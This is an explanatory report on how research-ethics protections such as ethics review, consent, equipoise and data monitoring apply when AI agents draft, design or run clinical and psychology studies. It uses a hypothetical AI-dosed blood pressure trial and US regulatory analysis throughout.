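# Protecting human participants when AI systems design or run biomedical experiments

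## What research protections do

Research protections are the rules and bodies that limit what scientists may do to people when studying them. Most were developed around the clinical trial, a study in which investigators give people a treatment and measure what happens. The people who take part are called participants, or "human subjects" in older laws. A sponsor, often a drug company or a university, starts the trial and has overall responsibility for it. An investigator is responsible for running it at a given site. Both work from a protocol, a written plan that fixes in advance who may join, what will happen to them and how statisticians will analyse the results.

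A hypothetical trial enrolls 400 adults with high blood pressure. Half receive a licensed drug at the usual doses. For the other half, an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools) chooses each dose within the licensed range. The main outcome is blood pressure at 12 weeks. The main danger is that too high a dose could make someone faint and injure themselves.

### Why research needs limits that ordinary care does not

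A doctor and an investigator may prescribe the same pill to the same person for different reasons. In 1979, a US national commission distinguished practice from research in *The Belmont Report*, from the US health department (HHS). It defined practice as what a clinician does solely for the good of an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so add to general knowledge. A surgeon who improvises is still practising, because novelty alone does not make something research. But when an activity combines research and care, any element of research means the activity needs review. All 400 people in the blood pressure trial need treatment and get it, but the trial still needs review because its purpose is to find out whether the agent doses better than usual care.

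The conflict between caring for patients and using them to help others is as old as the controlled trial. In 1747 James Lind, a British ship's surgeon, took 12 sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons were back at work within a week. Two others drank sea water, which Lind gave them to test his belief that it was a bad treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* uses the case to discuss whether Lind sacrificed patients in his care for the benefit of others. It also defines a study as posing "net risks" when a participant's own chance of benefit does not justify the risk of harm. A blood sample for purely scientific use carries a small net risk, and the first human dose of a new drug in a healthy volunteer may carry a large one. Even a trial whose overall benefits to participants justify its risks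 usually includes some procedures that pose net risks, because the investigator could have offered the treatment without them.

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, point out that investigators have legitimate interests in protecting participants, but also in finishing quickly, winning funding and advancing their careers. These interests can distort the judgment of well-meaning people without their noticing, for instance when someone in a hurry recruits whoever is easiest to find. The main international standard for drug trials, the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), published for Europe by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), therefore puts the rights, safety and well-being of participants before the interests of science and society.

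### Phases, randomisation and blinding

Researchers test new treatments in phases, and the whole process can take 10 to 15 years. In phase 1 they give the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what dose is safe enough to test further. These participants can expect little or no medical benefit, so much of the ethical worry about research centres on this phase. In phase 2 researchers give the drug to more people to study its risks further and look for the first signs that it helps. In phase 3 they rigorously compare it with the current treatment or a placebo (an inactive imitation) in hundreds or thousands of patients. The blood pressure trial has the form of a phase 3 trial, but the drug is already licensed and the trial tests a way of choosing doses.

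Randomisation means assigning participants to groups by chance. Lind picked sailors as alike as he could find and fed them the same rations, but he still decided who got the lemons, and that choice could have influenced the result. Investigators testing streptomycin against tuberculosis in the 1940s dealt with this by letting chance decide. In the blood pressure trial, doctors free to choose might steer their frailest patients towards usual dosing. The agent's group would then faint less often for reasons unrelated to the agent. Randomisation also raises an ethical problem, because it assigns treatment by something very like a coin toss, which would be malpractice if a doctor did it in ordinary care.

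Blinding (or masking) means keeping one or more of the parties in a trial unaware of who is in which group. In a single-blind trial, usually only the participants are unaware, while in a double-blind trial the investigators are unaware too. Blinding keeps hopes and expectations from influencing the measurements. It also prevents the people closest to the participants from seeing whether one group is doing worse than the other, so someone else has to monitor for this.

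### What each protection forbids, and when

The first protection is review by an ethics committee, an independent body of medical and lay members called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US. EMA recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside the medical sciences and one with no connection to the institution. The investigator may answer the committee's questions but has no vote. The investigator may not enrol anyone until the committee approves the trial, and may not change the protocol afterwards without returning to the committee, except to remove an immediate hazard or, where local rules allow, to make purely administrative changes. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, also let the committee require changes to a trial, reject it, or suspend it after unexpected serious harm.

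The committee mainly checks whether the investigator has minimised the risks and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Many ethicists also set an upper limit on risk. According to *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, nobody may offer even competent adults a place in a trial that would predictably kill them, however valuable the findings. US committees, whose role is to protect the people in the trial, must not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady warn in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that this restriction may leave out harms to communities from AI systems.

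Informed consent comes next, before any trial procedure. A person learns about the trial, can ask questions and voluntarily agrees to join. The Belmont commission broke consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. An investigator may not enrol people without their knowledge, hide a risk that might put them off, pressure them, or keep them once they want to leave. In the blood pressure trial, the investigator would need to tell participants that their group is assigned at random, that software may choose their dose, and that fainting is the known danger. If new information emerges later that might change a participant's mind, the investigator has to pass it on. The commission thought that volunteers may want to know considerably more than patients do, since they take on risks that their own care does not require.

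Emanuel and colleagues conclude that consent is neither sufficient nor necessary to make research ethical. A person can freely agree to a study that is badly designed or needlessly dangerous. And when a patient is unconscious and no relative is at hand, doctors are allowed, under strict conditions, to test emergency treatments without consent.

Equipoise covers part of what consent leaves open. It is real uncertainty, usually among experts, about which of the treatments being compared is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that what matters is uncertainty in the expert community. One doctor's hunch does not remove it, so Lind's private doubts about sea water did not rule out his trial as long as others disagreed. The equipoise requirement forbids randomly assigning people to a treatment that experts already know is inferior, even if the comparison would be scientifically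 sound. Emanuel and colleagues give the example of trials that compared new anti-sickness drugs with placebo in cancer patients on chemotherapy, when doctors already had drugs that worked, though imperfectly. Doctors would have learned nothing they needed to know from seeing a new drug beat placebo. The requirement applies when investigators design the trial, and again as results build up and the uncertainty shrinks. It does not protect healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials, for whom joining is never the better medical option. Their protection has to come from limits on risk, together with consent.

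A data monitoring board is an independent group that reviews the unblinded results at intervals during a trial, in interim analyses, and advises the sponsor to continue, modify or stop. In the blood pressure trial, it would compare injuries from fainting in the two groups of 200. Because the board sees these figures and the investigator does not, the investigator cannot stop the trial when the results happen to look good or explain away a worrying trend. The protection is limited because, under EMA's definition, a sponsor "may" set up such a board but does not have to, and the board can only make recommendations.

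A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for halting a trial or a dose. Under the blood pressure protocol, the agent's dosing might end once its group has had a set number more fainting injuries than the other group. The investigator may not change that number after seeing the data and put the injuries down to bad luck. The rule takes effect as soon as someone counts enough injuries, which may well be between board meetings.

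### Where the duties come from

The oldest of the founding texts is *The Nuremberg Code* (reprinted in the British Medical Journal, 1996), ten standards for permissible experiments that judges at Nuremberg listed in 1947 at the criminal trial of Nazi doctors. The first and longest standard makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The ninth lets the participant end the experiment, and the tenth requires the scientist in charge to stop if there is probable cause to believe that continuing would injure, disable or kill the participant. The judges did not provide for independent review, and their first standard appears to rule out research with anyone who cannot consent, including children and people with advanced dementia.

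The World Medical Association (WMA) tried to close these gaps with the Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964. The declaration allows a representative to consent for someone who cannot, and it requires research to have an independent committee's approval. The latest revision dates from 2024, and WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* lists scientific rigour and a considered distribution of benefits, risks and burdens among the revision's themes.

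The US set up the Belmont commission after the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The commission's report rests on three principles. Respect for persons, the basis of consent, means honouring people's decisions and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms; committees apply it when they weigh risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it.

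Emanuel and colleagues thought that each of these texts bore the marks of the scandal or gap that had prompted it, and in 2000 they combined them into seven requirements:

- social or scientific value
- scientific validity
- fair selection of participants
- a favourable balance of risks and benefits
- independent review
- informed consent
- respect for participants, including those who decline or withdraw

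Scientific validity is an ethical duty because a study too small or careless to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing.

### The investigator behind the rules

All of these protections assume a human investigator who works slowly and can be identified and punished. The founding texts do not state this assumption, but the detailed rules depend on it.

An AI agent can make many decisions between ethics committee reviews. FDA rules require committees to review a running trial at least once a year, and anything beyond a minor change must wait for a meeting that most members attend. This is workable if little can happen between meetings. In the blood pressure trial, a clinic that saw the agent's 200 participants every four weeks would make about 600 dosing decisions in 12 weeks, while an agent that reconsidered every dose daily would make 16,800. If everyone joined at once, the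 trial would end before the first yearly review was due. None of those decisions would count as a change to the protocol if each stayed within the approved limits, meaning the range of actions, doses and messages that the ethics committee has authorised the AI system to choose among.

The rules also rely on a named person being responsible. EMA defines the investigator as a person, expects the committee to see evidence of that person's qualifications, and defines a signature as the mark of an individual. Whoever leads the consent discussion signs the form to attest that the participant apparently understood. Records are a partial exception, because EMA's definition of an audit trail, the log of who changed what and when, already covers automated actions. But a log showing that an AI agent altered an entry may not show who should be held responsible for the change.

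Research protections also rely on the threat of punishment. The first standard of *The Nuremberg Code* makes checking the quality of consent a personal duty that nobody may delegate "with impunity". History supports this emphasis, since Germany's 1931 research guidelines prohibited much of what the Nazi doctors did and were legally in force throughout, but did not stop them. Today a committee can suspend a trial and must report serious breaches to the FDA. Such measures deter investigators because they have careers to lose, though the same interest in their careers tempts them to cut corners. An AI agent has no licence or reputation at stake, though its makers and users do.

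Human trials never fitted this picture perfectly, because sponsors are often companies and investigators hand much of the daily work to other people and firms. EMA lets an investigator delegate tasks but holds the investigator ultimately responsible, and the same rule could apply when the task goes to an AI agent. The rule ensures that someone can be punished. Whether it also keeps participants safe depends on how much of the agent's work that person can follow, and 16,800 dosing decisions in 12 weeks is a lot to follow. The question is therefore which of these protections still work when an AI system writes the protocol, assigns the treatments, talks to the participants or keeps the records, and which worked only because a person did those things.

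## Describing what the AI system does in the experiment

The application to the ethics committee should first state what the AI agent decides, because that affects how much of the agent's work an investigator can follow. The MRCT Center, a clinical research policy group in Boston, distinguishes AI as the experimental intervention, which the trial tests, from AI as an ancillary tool that helps with design, recruitment or analysis. Investigators compare an intervention with something else and count its harms, but a tool's errors may go uncounted. The distinction also doesn't specify how much the AI decides, since software that screens health records is classed as a tool even though it can determine who gets into the trial.

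### Four roles

An AI system can draft a trial's documents, design the trial, choose treatments while it is under way, or run the whole trial. These roles differ mainly in who can still intervene and how soon they can do so.

| Role | What the AI decides | Who can step in | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | The wording of the protocol, consent form or reports | Trial staff and the ethics committee | Before anyone joins, with days or weeks to read |
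| Designing the study | The question, who may join, how many people, which outcomes | Trial staff and the ethics committee | Before the trial starts; after that, mostly at the committee's next meeting |
| Choosing treatments | Which drug or dose each participant gets | The investigator or treating doctor | Before the dose if the system waits for approval; otherwise hours or days after it |
| Running the study end to end | Potentially all of the above, plus recruitment, messages and analysis | Whoever controls the launch and can shut the system down | At the pauses its developers built in, or when someone notices a problem |

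People can catch an AI system's drafting and design errors before they affect a participant, but they will sometimes miss them. If an AI-written consent form for the blood pressure trial left out the risk of fainting and nobody noticed, it would mislead everyone who signed it. When an AI system chooses treatments, or an algorithm assigns participants to groups as results come in, the committee can do little except set the approved limits in advance. An end-to-end system also removes the handovers between people, where someone might have noticed a mistake.

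Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting at which regulators, drug companies, clinicians and patient organisations ranked uses of AI in trials by risk. They ranked document drafting as low risk and decisions that directly affect patients as high risk, and wanted rigorous validation for the latter. They also concluded that people cannot review every AI output at scale. The alternatives they discussed were to send only risky or uncertain cases to a person, or to have a second AI agent monitor the first and raise an alarm, though they warned that this could make the whole system more fragile. A trial "with human oversight" might therefore have a doctor who approves every dose or one who sees only the few doses that software selects, so the application should state which.

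### Three psychology studies run by agents

The fullest published example of AI agents running a study on people comes from psychology, not medicine. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system of more than 50 AI agents that developed three studies of visual memory, mental rotation (turning shapes in the mind) and the vividness of mental images. The participants were online volunteers who did visual tasks and filled in a questionnaire, and none received a drug or any other treatment. Wehr and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration of AI agents carrying out a whole experiment with human participants.

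The researchers chose two tasks and the questionnaire, supplied them already built into a web page with the participant information and consent form, and limited the agents to what the ethics approval allowed. The agents then searched the literature, proposed hypotheses, calculated how many participants they needed and wrote down their planned analysis before seeing any data. One agent wrote code that set up a draft study on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. After data collection, other agents cleaned and analysed the data and wrote a manuscript for each study.

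Each study took about 17 hours of computing, not counting data collection, and cost about $114. Payments to participants added about $4,500. Analysis took half of the computing time. Choosing a question took about two hours, designing the method 17 minutes, and preparing the recruitment 30 seconds. When a system can go from no idea to a study ready for launch in under two and a half hours, every human check looks like a delay, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to skip any check it can.

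Wehr and colleagues kept several human checks. Australia's Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee approved the studies. A person then checked the recruitment settings and launched the study by hand, though the system could have done this with a single command and the researchers describe the manual step as "not technically necessary". Two experimenters watched for messages from participants throughout data collection. The software's safeguards mostly protected the computers, with limits on running time and storage, checks on downloaded code, and activity logs. The team chose to launch the study manually and watch for messages, and another team could skip both steps unless its ethics committee required them.

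The team recruited the 288 participants planned for the first study, but one produced no data and ten did not finish, which left 277. The agents then planned two more studies and calculated that they needed 120 and 566 people, but they analysed the first study's data for both. Reusing the data meant that nobody new had to take part. But the third study had less than half the people it needed, so its finding that visual memory had negligible links with broader spatial reasoning is weaker evidence than the agents had planned for. If this had been a drug trial, an ethics committee that had approved a protocol for 566 people would want to know why the analysis went ahead with 277.

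Expert reviewers found the manuscripts clear, well grounded in the literature and statistically competent, but with some errors that a trial auditor would recognise. One manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Another was unclear about whether the agents had applied their planned threshold of 70% or one of 65%. Some claims had no support in the data. Wehr and colleagues also found that the agents' later checks tended to miss mistakes made early on, in the question or the design, so a human check does most good before recruitment starts. Explore Science, which owns the system, funded the work and employs four of the seven authors, though the team has published the data and the agents' outputs for others to inspect.

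### Trial software tested without patients

The nearest medical counterpart is Project Loom, run by i-Cubed, the innovation centre of the Duke Clinical Research Institute. According to Hornik and Proch (2026), in *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI In A Proof-Of-Concept Trial*, i-Cubed tried out AI platforms from several technology partners on five parts of a trial:

- writing the study documents
- preparing and reviewing the ethics committee's paperwork
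- finding suitable participants
- screening participants and talking to them through a chatbot
- moving data into the trial database and reporting the results

Going from a short trial synopsis to a final report took one to two weeks, while separate teams would normally take many months. Data transfer into the trial database was near-perfect, though Hornik, an associate director of i-Cubed, gives no exact figure. But no platform identified the eligible patients in a set of synthetic (artificially generated) health records without human help.

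Loom appears to have involved no real participants. Hornik mentions "participant interactions", but the health records were synthetic, and Hornik reports no enrolled patients, treatments or health outcomes. The project is therefore evidence that AI agents can produce a trial's paperwork and move its data, but not of what happens when a frightened or confused person writes to the chatbot.

The failure to find eligible patients raises doubts about the judgment of the experts who met at Duke that AI screening of health records is a low-risk use. Their judgment is reasonable if a staff member checks each candidate against the criteria before enrolment. If nobody does, a platform that misreads one criterion could put someone into a trial of a drug that is dangerous for them. The Regenstrief Institute is evaluating an AI system that matches patients to trials during live cancer care at IU Health,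 a hospital network in Indiana, because it believes synthetic data cannot reproduce those conditions.

EmulatRx, a system that researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine published in July 2026, helps design clinical trials. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes the system's five agents. The "Trialist" reads past studies and outlines a trial. The "Informatician" turns the entry criteria into database queries that find matching patients, the "Clinician" checks that the design makes medical sense, and the "Statistician" estimates how well the treatment would work. The "Supervisor" coordinates the other four. A human expert can follow the agents' exchanges, pause the process, correct a decision or ask them to reconsider.

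The researchers validated EmulatRx on past, de-identified patient records using target trial emulation. This method applies the rules of a randomised trial to records of ordinary care, identifying who would have qualified, which treatment they received and how they fared afterwards. Because doctors did not assign treatments at random, the analysis has to adjust for differences between the groups. EmulatRx reproduced many of the effects that earlier trials reported, in conditions including heart failure, septic shock and Alzheimer's disease. The validation did not change any patient's care. The system still needs testing on records from other hospitals.

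Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the system's mistakes in more detail in *TrialGenie*, a preprint that uses its earlier name. They had four language models translate the entry criteria of five trials into database queries. The best, GPT-4o, made 12 errors, and the others made between 47 and 59. GPT-4o made five of its errors on the trial with the most complex criteria and one on the trial with the simplest. These models are now out of date, and newer ones probably do better. Translations of complicated criteria are still worth checking, because some of these criteria are meant to exclude people whom the treatment could harm.

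The earlier version could also propose changes to the criteria. When too few patients qualified, the "Clinician" agent might suggest relaxing an exclusion. The "Statistician" could calculate how much each criterion changed the estimated effect of the treatment, to help the other agents decide whether to keep it. These changes could open trials to people whom investigators exclude out of habit, but they could also remove a criterion that protects a small group from a rare harm, since that harm might barely affect the estimate. The person reviewing the design therefore needs to see which exclusions the agents dropped and why.

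Agents are currently better at analysing trials than at deciding what to do next. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated trials in which the true effect of the treatment was known. The best agents, working from messy records, came within 6% of an analysis that accounted for how the data had arisen. The best model's rate of serious misses had fallen from 15% of tasks to 1% over the previous year. But when agents managed whole drug programmes, choosing what evidence to buy and when to stop, the best achieved 48% of the value available to a decision-maker with perfect knowledge, while a developer that followed fixed rules achieved 58%. A sponsor might therefore reasonably let an agent analyse the blood pressure trial, but would have less reason to let it decide whether the trial should continue.

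### How widely trials use agents

Most drug companies are still new to using AI in trials. *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* (Buntz, 2026) reports a survey of 200 senior people at drug and biotech companies and the firms that run trials for them. A third said their organisations used AI in anything from a handful to a majority of their trials. Of those using it in trial operations, 82% had been doing so for 18 months or less. Only 63% said they required human oversight. Medidata, which sells trial software, commissioned the survey. The questions covered AI in general, so the share using agents may well be lower.

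Companies that sell agents describe a limited role for them. An executive at eClinical Solutions told Buntz that they knew of no customer whose agents both process trial data and make decisions without a person, and that no agent acts without human approval. At Medable, another software company, an agent searches the records for discrepancies, such as a participant who has started a new medicine with no matching report of an adverse event (any harm during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it). Staff often do other work while it searches. One eClinical tool shows how confident it is in each piece of data processing, and reviewers spend less time on the pieces with higher confidence. A person still approves everything, but reviewers will give the least attention to mistakes the tool makes with high confidence.

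Claims about time and money need similar care. ConcertAI's (2026) statement that its new platform will "radically shorten" trials is a sales claim. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* reported an estimate by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development that Medable's agent could speed up the development of a cancer drug by about 10 weeks and save up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials. Tufts modelled these figures from data on actual use and industry benchmarks. It did not compare trials with and without the agent, and staff time spent checking the agent's work could cancel some of the saving. Neither claim concerns the safety of participants.

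### Agents and real patients

In the largest recent test of AI on real patients, the AI advised clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to use the medical record system with or without help from a language model. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The investigators found no serious harm caused by the AI. However, a clinician treated every patient, so the trial cannot show how safe the same advice would be if software acted on it directly.

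*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports a randomised trial. The chatbot was meant to help patients move from a primary care doctor to a specialist, a more limited role than choosing their treatment.

Agents with more freedom are mostly still at the planning stage. *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, an October 2026 protocol, sets out a feasibility study of an agent that would help doctors cut back medicines for older people with diabetes and high blood pressure. It describes most earlier work on AI and medication as small and exploratory, or as based on old records. The US health research agency ARPA-H plans an agent, ADVOCATE, that would care for patients directly, around the clock, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Evaluating Clinical Agentic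 AI* (2026). The SYMPHONY consortium is preparing to test agents for heart failure. Its technical lead, the cardiologist Manesh Patel, sums up AI in medicine as "great promise but little proof" in Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published medical trial in which an AI agent of this kind chose treatments for real patients without a clinician making the final decision. According to the Milken Institute (2026), the FDA's real-time trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen are instead meant to show that signals from a trial can be shared as they arise.

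### Classifying the blood pressure trial

The hypothetical blood pressure trial would go a step further than any of these studies, and there is some reason to think it worth doing. In *Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management* (2026), the model's suggestions for people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure largely matched what cardiologists had prescribed. Patients whose prescriptions matched the model's suggestions were more likely to have their blood pressure under control a month later. But the model made its suggestions afterwards, from case summaries, so they influenced nobody's treatment.

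In the hypothetical trial, people write the protocol and the consent form, and 200 of the 400 participants are randomly assigned to the agent's group. They measure their blood pressure at home and report any symptoms through an app. Every day the agent reads the new entries and each person's medical record, and keeps or changes the dose within the licensed range. The app notifies each participant of the decision the next morning. The agent cannot switch anyone to another drug, recruit participants, change the protocol or decide what counts as a fainting injury. A trial doctor can see and overrule every decision, or switch the agent off and return everyone to usual dosing, but the agent does not wait for the doctor's approval.

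The agent's role is therefore to choose treatments. It is also the intervention being tested, so the usual-dosing group provides a direct comparison. The agent belongs in the high-risk category because its decisions directly affect patients. If the sponsor also used a language model to draft the consent form, the application should describe that use separately because the AI's role there is different.

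Under this set-up, the doctor has only overnight to catch a bad dose. Checking all 200 decisions at two minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes every day, which few trials could fund and few doctors could do attentively for 12 weeks. The sponsor could instead require approval only when the agent proposes raising a dose, since people faint when the dose is too high. If the agent proposed ten increases a day, the doctor could check them in 20 minutes.

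## Deciding which rules apply and who is responsible

Once the sponsor has described what the AI agent does, the sponsor can work out which laws apply to the trial. The US has two main sets of rules. The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) covers human research that federal agencies conduct or support. The FDA has separate rules in 21 CFR for research on the products it regulates. Parts 50 and 56 cover consent and ethics committees, part 312 covers drug trials, and part 812 covers medical device trials. A project can fall under both sets, one or neither.

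### Is it research, and is there a human participant?

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the rule, held a workshop on how it applies to AI. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) describes how Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech applied the definition to four hypothetical studies of eating. Serving people one meal with the television on and another with it off counted as research, whether or not anyone published the results. So did having a robot teach people about food. The answer was less clear when investigators used old, de-identified data in an algorithm to predict how much people would eat, since they could say that they were only training software. In the fourth study, the investigators themselves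 removed the names before using the data, and Jenkins suspected that ethics committees would disagree about this case.

The definition of research depends on purpose, and an organisation can often describe its purpose in more than one way. A hospital that uses the dosing agent for all its patients and tracks how often they faint may call this quality improvement. If it randomises patients to learn whether agents dose better than doctors, it is doing research, though the patients may run the same risk. The FDA's drug rules are less open to interpretation because they treat any use of a drug as an experiment, except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice.

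For the Common Rule to apply, the research must also involve a "human subject". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), this means someone from whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is. Everyone in the blood pressure trial qualifies. The people whose old records were used to train the agent may not, and Jenkins expected many AI projects to fall outside the rule or get only limited review.

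In *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, warns against the common assumption that human-subjects rules no longer apply once names are removed from data. The title uses the term that an executive order has substituted for AI. FDA rules do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data, and NIH interprets them as treating the data itself as a human subject, much like a blood sample. Under this interpretation, a team that trains software on de-identified records to detect people who might develop a disease needs committee review from the training stage onwards. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, describe trials that analyse de-identified data as exempt.

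The two positions are compatible if the software is not a medical device, because the FDA's device rules then do not apply. NIH reads those rules cautiously, since they mention people and their specimens but not their data. A team training the blood pressure agent on old records would still be wise to follow NIH's reading. EmulatRx probably falls outside the device rules because it designs trials and does not treat patients.

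De-identification may also protect people less than it used to. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs ethics committees at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, told the OHRP workshop that AI can identify individuals by matching supposedly anonymous datasets. The Common Rule requires regulators to re-examine what counts as identifiable every four years, which is a long time given how quickly AI is advancing.

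### Is there federal money or a regulated product?

A hospital that receives federal grants does not have to apply the Common Rule to all its research. Institutions assure the government in writing that they will follow the rule, but this assurance now covers only federally conducted or supported research, according to a summary of the current version by Geisinger, a Pennsylvania hospital system. In 2015 the government proposed extending the rule to all clinical trials at US institutions that receive federal research support, even if the trial was privately funded (Hinshaw & Culbertson, *Common Rule Research Alert*). The final 2017 version left this out. A privately funded trial of a new surgical technique can therefore fall outside both sets of federal rules if it tests no drug or device. Some states fill part of this gap. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research,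 regardless of funding.

The FDA's authority depends on the product being tested, so its rules also apply to privately funded trials. If a federally funded trial tests a drug or device, it must follow both the FDA's rules and those for federally funded research. Congress told HHS in 2016 to harmonise the two sets of rules as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do so in 2022 but had not finished it by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

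### Is the AI a device under test or a tool?

NIH also distinguishes testing an AI system from using one as a tool, for instance to extract data from medical records or assign participants to groups. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Such software may be an investigational device under FDA rules when a study tests it.

Some software that advises doctors is exempt from the definition, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

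- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it makes recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

The blood pressure agent fails the third condition because it sends doses straight to participants. Requiring a doctor to approve only the increases would not solve this, since the agent would still lower doses on its own. Even if a doctor had to approve every dose, a doctor clicking through 200 a day would probably rely mainly on the software.

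The sponsor must then ask whether the device poses a significant risk. If it does, the trial needs the FDA's approval as well as the ethics committee's. If it does not, the committee's approval is enough and the sponsor has lighter duties. An AI agent that could make people faint by giving them too much of a drug probably poses a significant risk.

### Koko and the gap in the law

The best-known AI experiment to fall into the gap did not involve a drug. Koko was an online service where people could describe their troubles anonymously and get short, supportive replies from other users. For a few days it let users reply with the help of drafts from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way. The AI-assisted messages got higher ratings than messages people wrote alone, and response times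 fell by half. But Morris added that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

Many readers took this to mean that distressed people had been part of an experiment without knowing it. They questioned the lack of apparent consent and ethics review. Morris answered that the wording had been misleading, that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. Morris also argued that the experiment was exempt from the consent requirement. Critics replied that a helper who chooses to use an AI draft cannot consent for the person who receives it.

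Both sides could have a point, because "exempt" can mean two things. Some studies fall under the Common Rule but fit one of its exempt categories, and OHRP advises institutions not to let investigators make that decision themselves. Other studies fall outside the rule, and Koko's was probably one of them. It looks like research, because it compared two ways of supporting people and drew a general lesson. It also had human participants, since information gathered by interacting with people counts even if it is anonymous. But there is no sign that federal money paid for it, and supportive messages with no claim to treat an illness are unlikely to be a medical device. Federal law therefore probably required no review, even though some recipients may have been in a fragile state. The results Morris posted covered ratings and speed, but not harm.

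Koko is unlikely to be an isolated case. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind told the OHRP workshop that ethics committees review surprisingly few of the AI studies that involve participants. Private rules cover some of the rest. Many medical journals will not publish a study on people without evidence of ethics review, and Apple requires such review for apps that conduct health research. A company that tests on a website and doesn't plan to publish can avoid both requirements.

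### The blood pressure trial run by a hospital and by an app company

Suppose a university hospital runs the trial with an NIH grant. An app company then runs the same trial with its own money, employing doctors who prescribe online. Finally, the company drops the drug and compares AI-written tips on sleep and stress with tips written by its staff.

| Question | Hospital, federal grant | App company, same trial | App company, wellness tips |
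|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes | Yes | Probably, though the company may call it product testing |
| Are there human participants? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Common Rule apply? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the FDA's drug rules apply? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the AI a device under test? | Yes | Yes | No, if the company makes no claims about disease |
| Does federal law require ethics review? | Yes | Yes | No |

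The company gains little by paying for the drug trial itself. Under the drug rules, a trial of a licensed drug can sometimes go ahead without the FDA's advance permission, but only if the dosing does not significantly increase the risk and the trial has ethics review and consent. The device rules would apply in any case.

In the wellness version, the company could recruit 400 people and assign them at random without telling any committee. Its legal position depends heavily on what it says the product is for. If it advertised the tips as a treatment for high blood pressure, the software would probably count as a medical device. Even without that claim, the AI might tell someone that their tablets are making them tired and that they could try a few days without them. The risk to that person depends on the message, whatever the company's advertising says. A company that tests AI messages on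 people with a known illness should therefore get independent review even if the law does not require it.

### Who can be the investigator

FDA rules define an investigator as an individual who actually conducts the study. In a drug trial, this is the person "under whose immediate direction" participants receive the drug or, if a team does the work, the team's responsible leader. Companies, universities and government agencies can be sponsors but not investigators, and an AI agent cannot be an investigator either. In most trials of unlicensed drugs, the investigator also signs a commitment to conduct or supervise the study personally, and the FDA can bar investigators who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules. Under the Common Rule, the investigator is responsible for seeking consent and giving people enough opportunity to think it over (Federal Register, 2024).

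The trial doctor would be the investigator in the blood pressure trial. It is less clear whether the doctor is directing the treatment, because a participant may take a dose before the doctor has reviewed it. The nearest precedent is a standing order, under which nurses adjust doses within limits that a doctor has written down. But a doctor can read the whole standing order beforehand and know what a nurse will do with a given reading, whereas nobody can learn what a language model will do by reading it. The doctor would have a stronger claim to be directing treatment if the protocol stated which readings justify a dose increase and the software blocked all other increases.

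### What the sponsor, the investigator and the vendor owe

ICH E6(R3), the international standard for drug trials, sets out who is responsible for work that one party delegates to another. Its main text dates from January 2025 and its second annex from June 2026, according to the MRCT Center. *U.S. FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, calls it the most significant modernisation of trial standards in three decades. The FDA issued it as guidance, which, unlike regulations, does not bind sponsors. The agency had not set a compliance date when the Association of Clinical Research Professionals published *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025).

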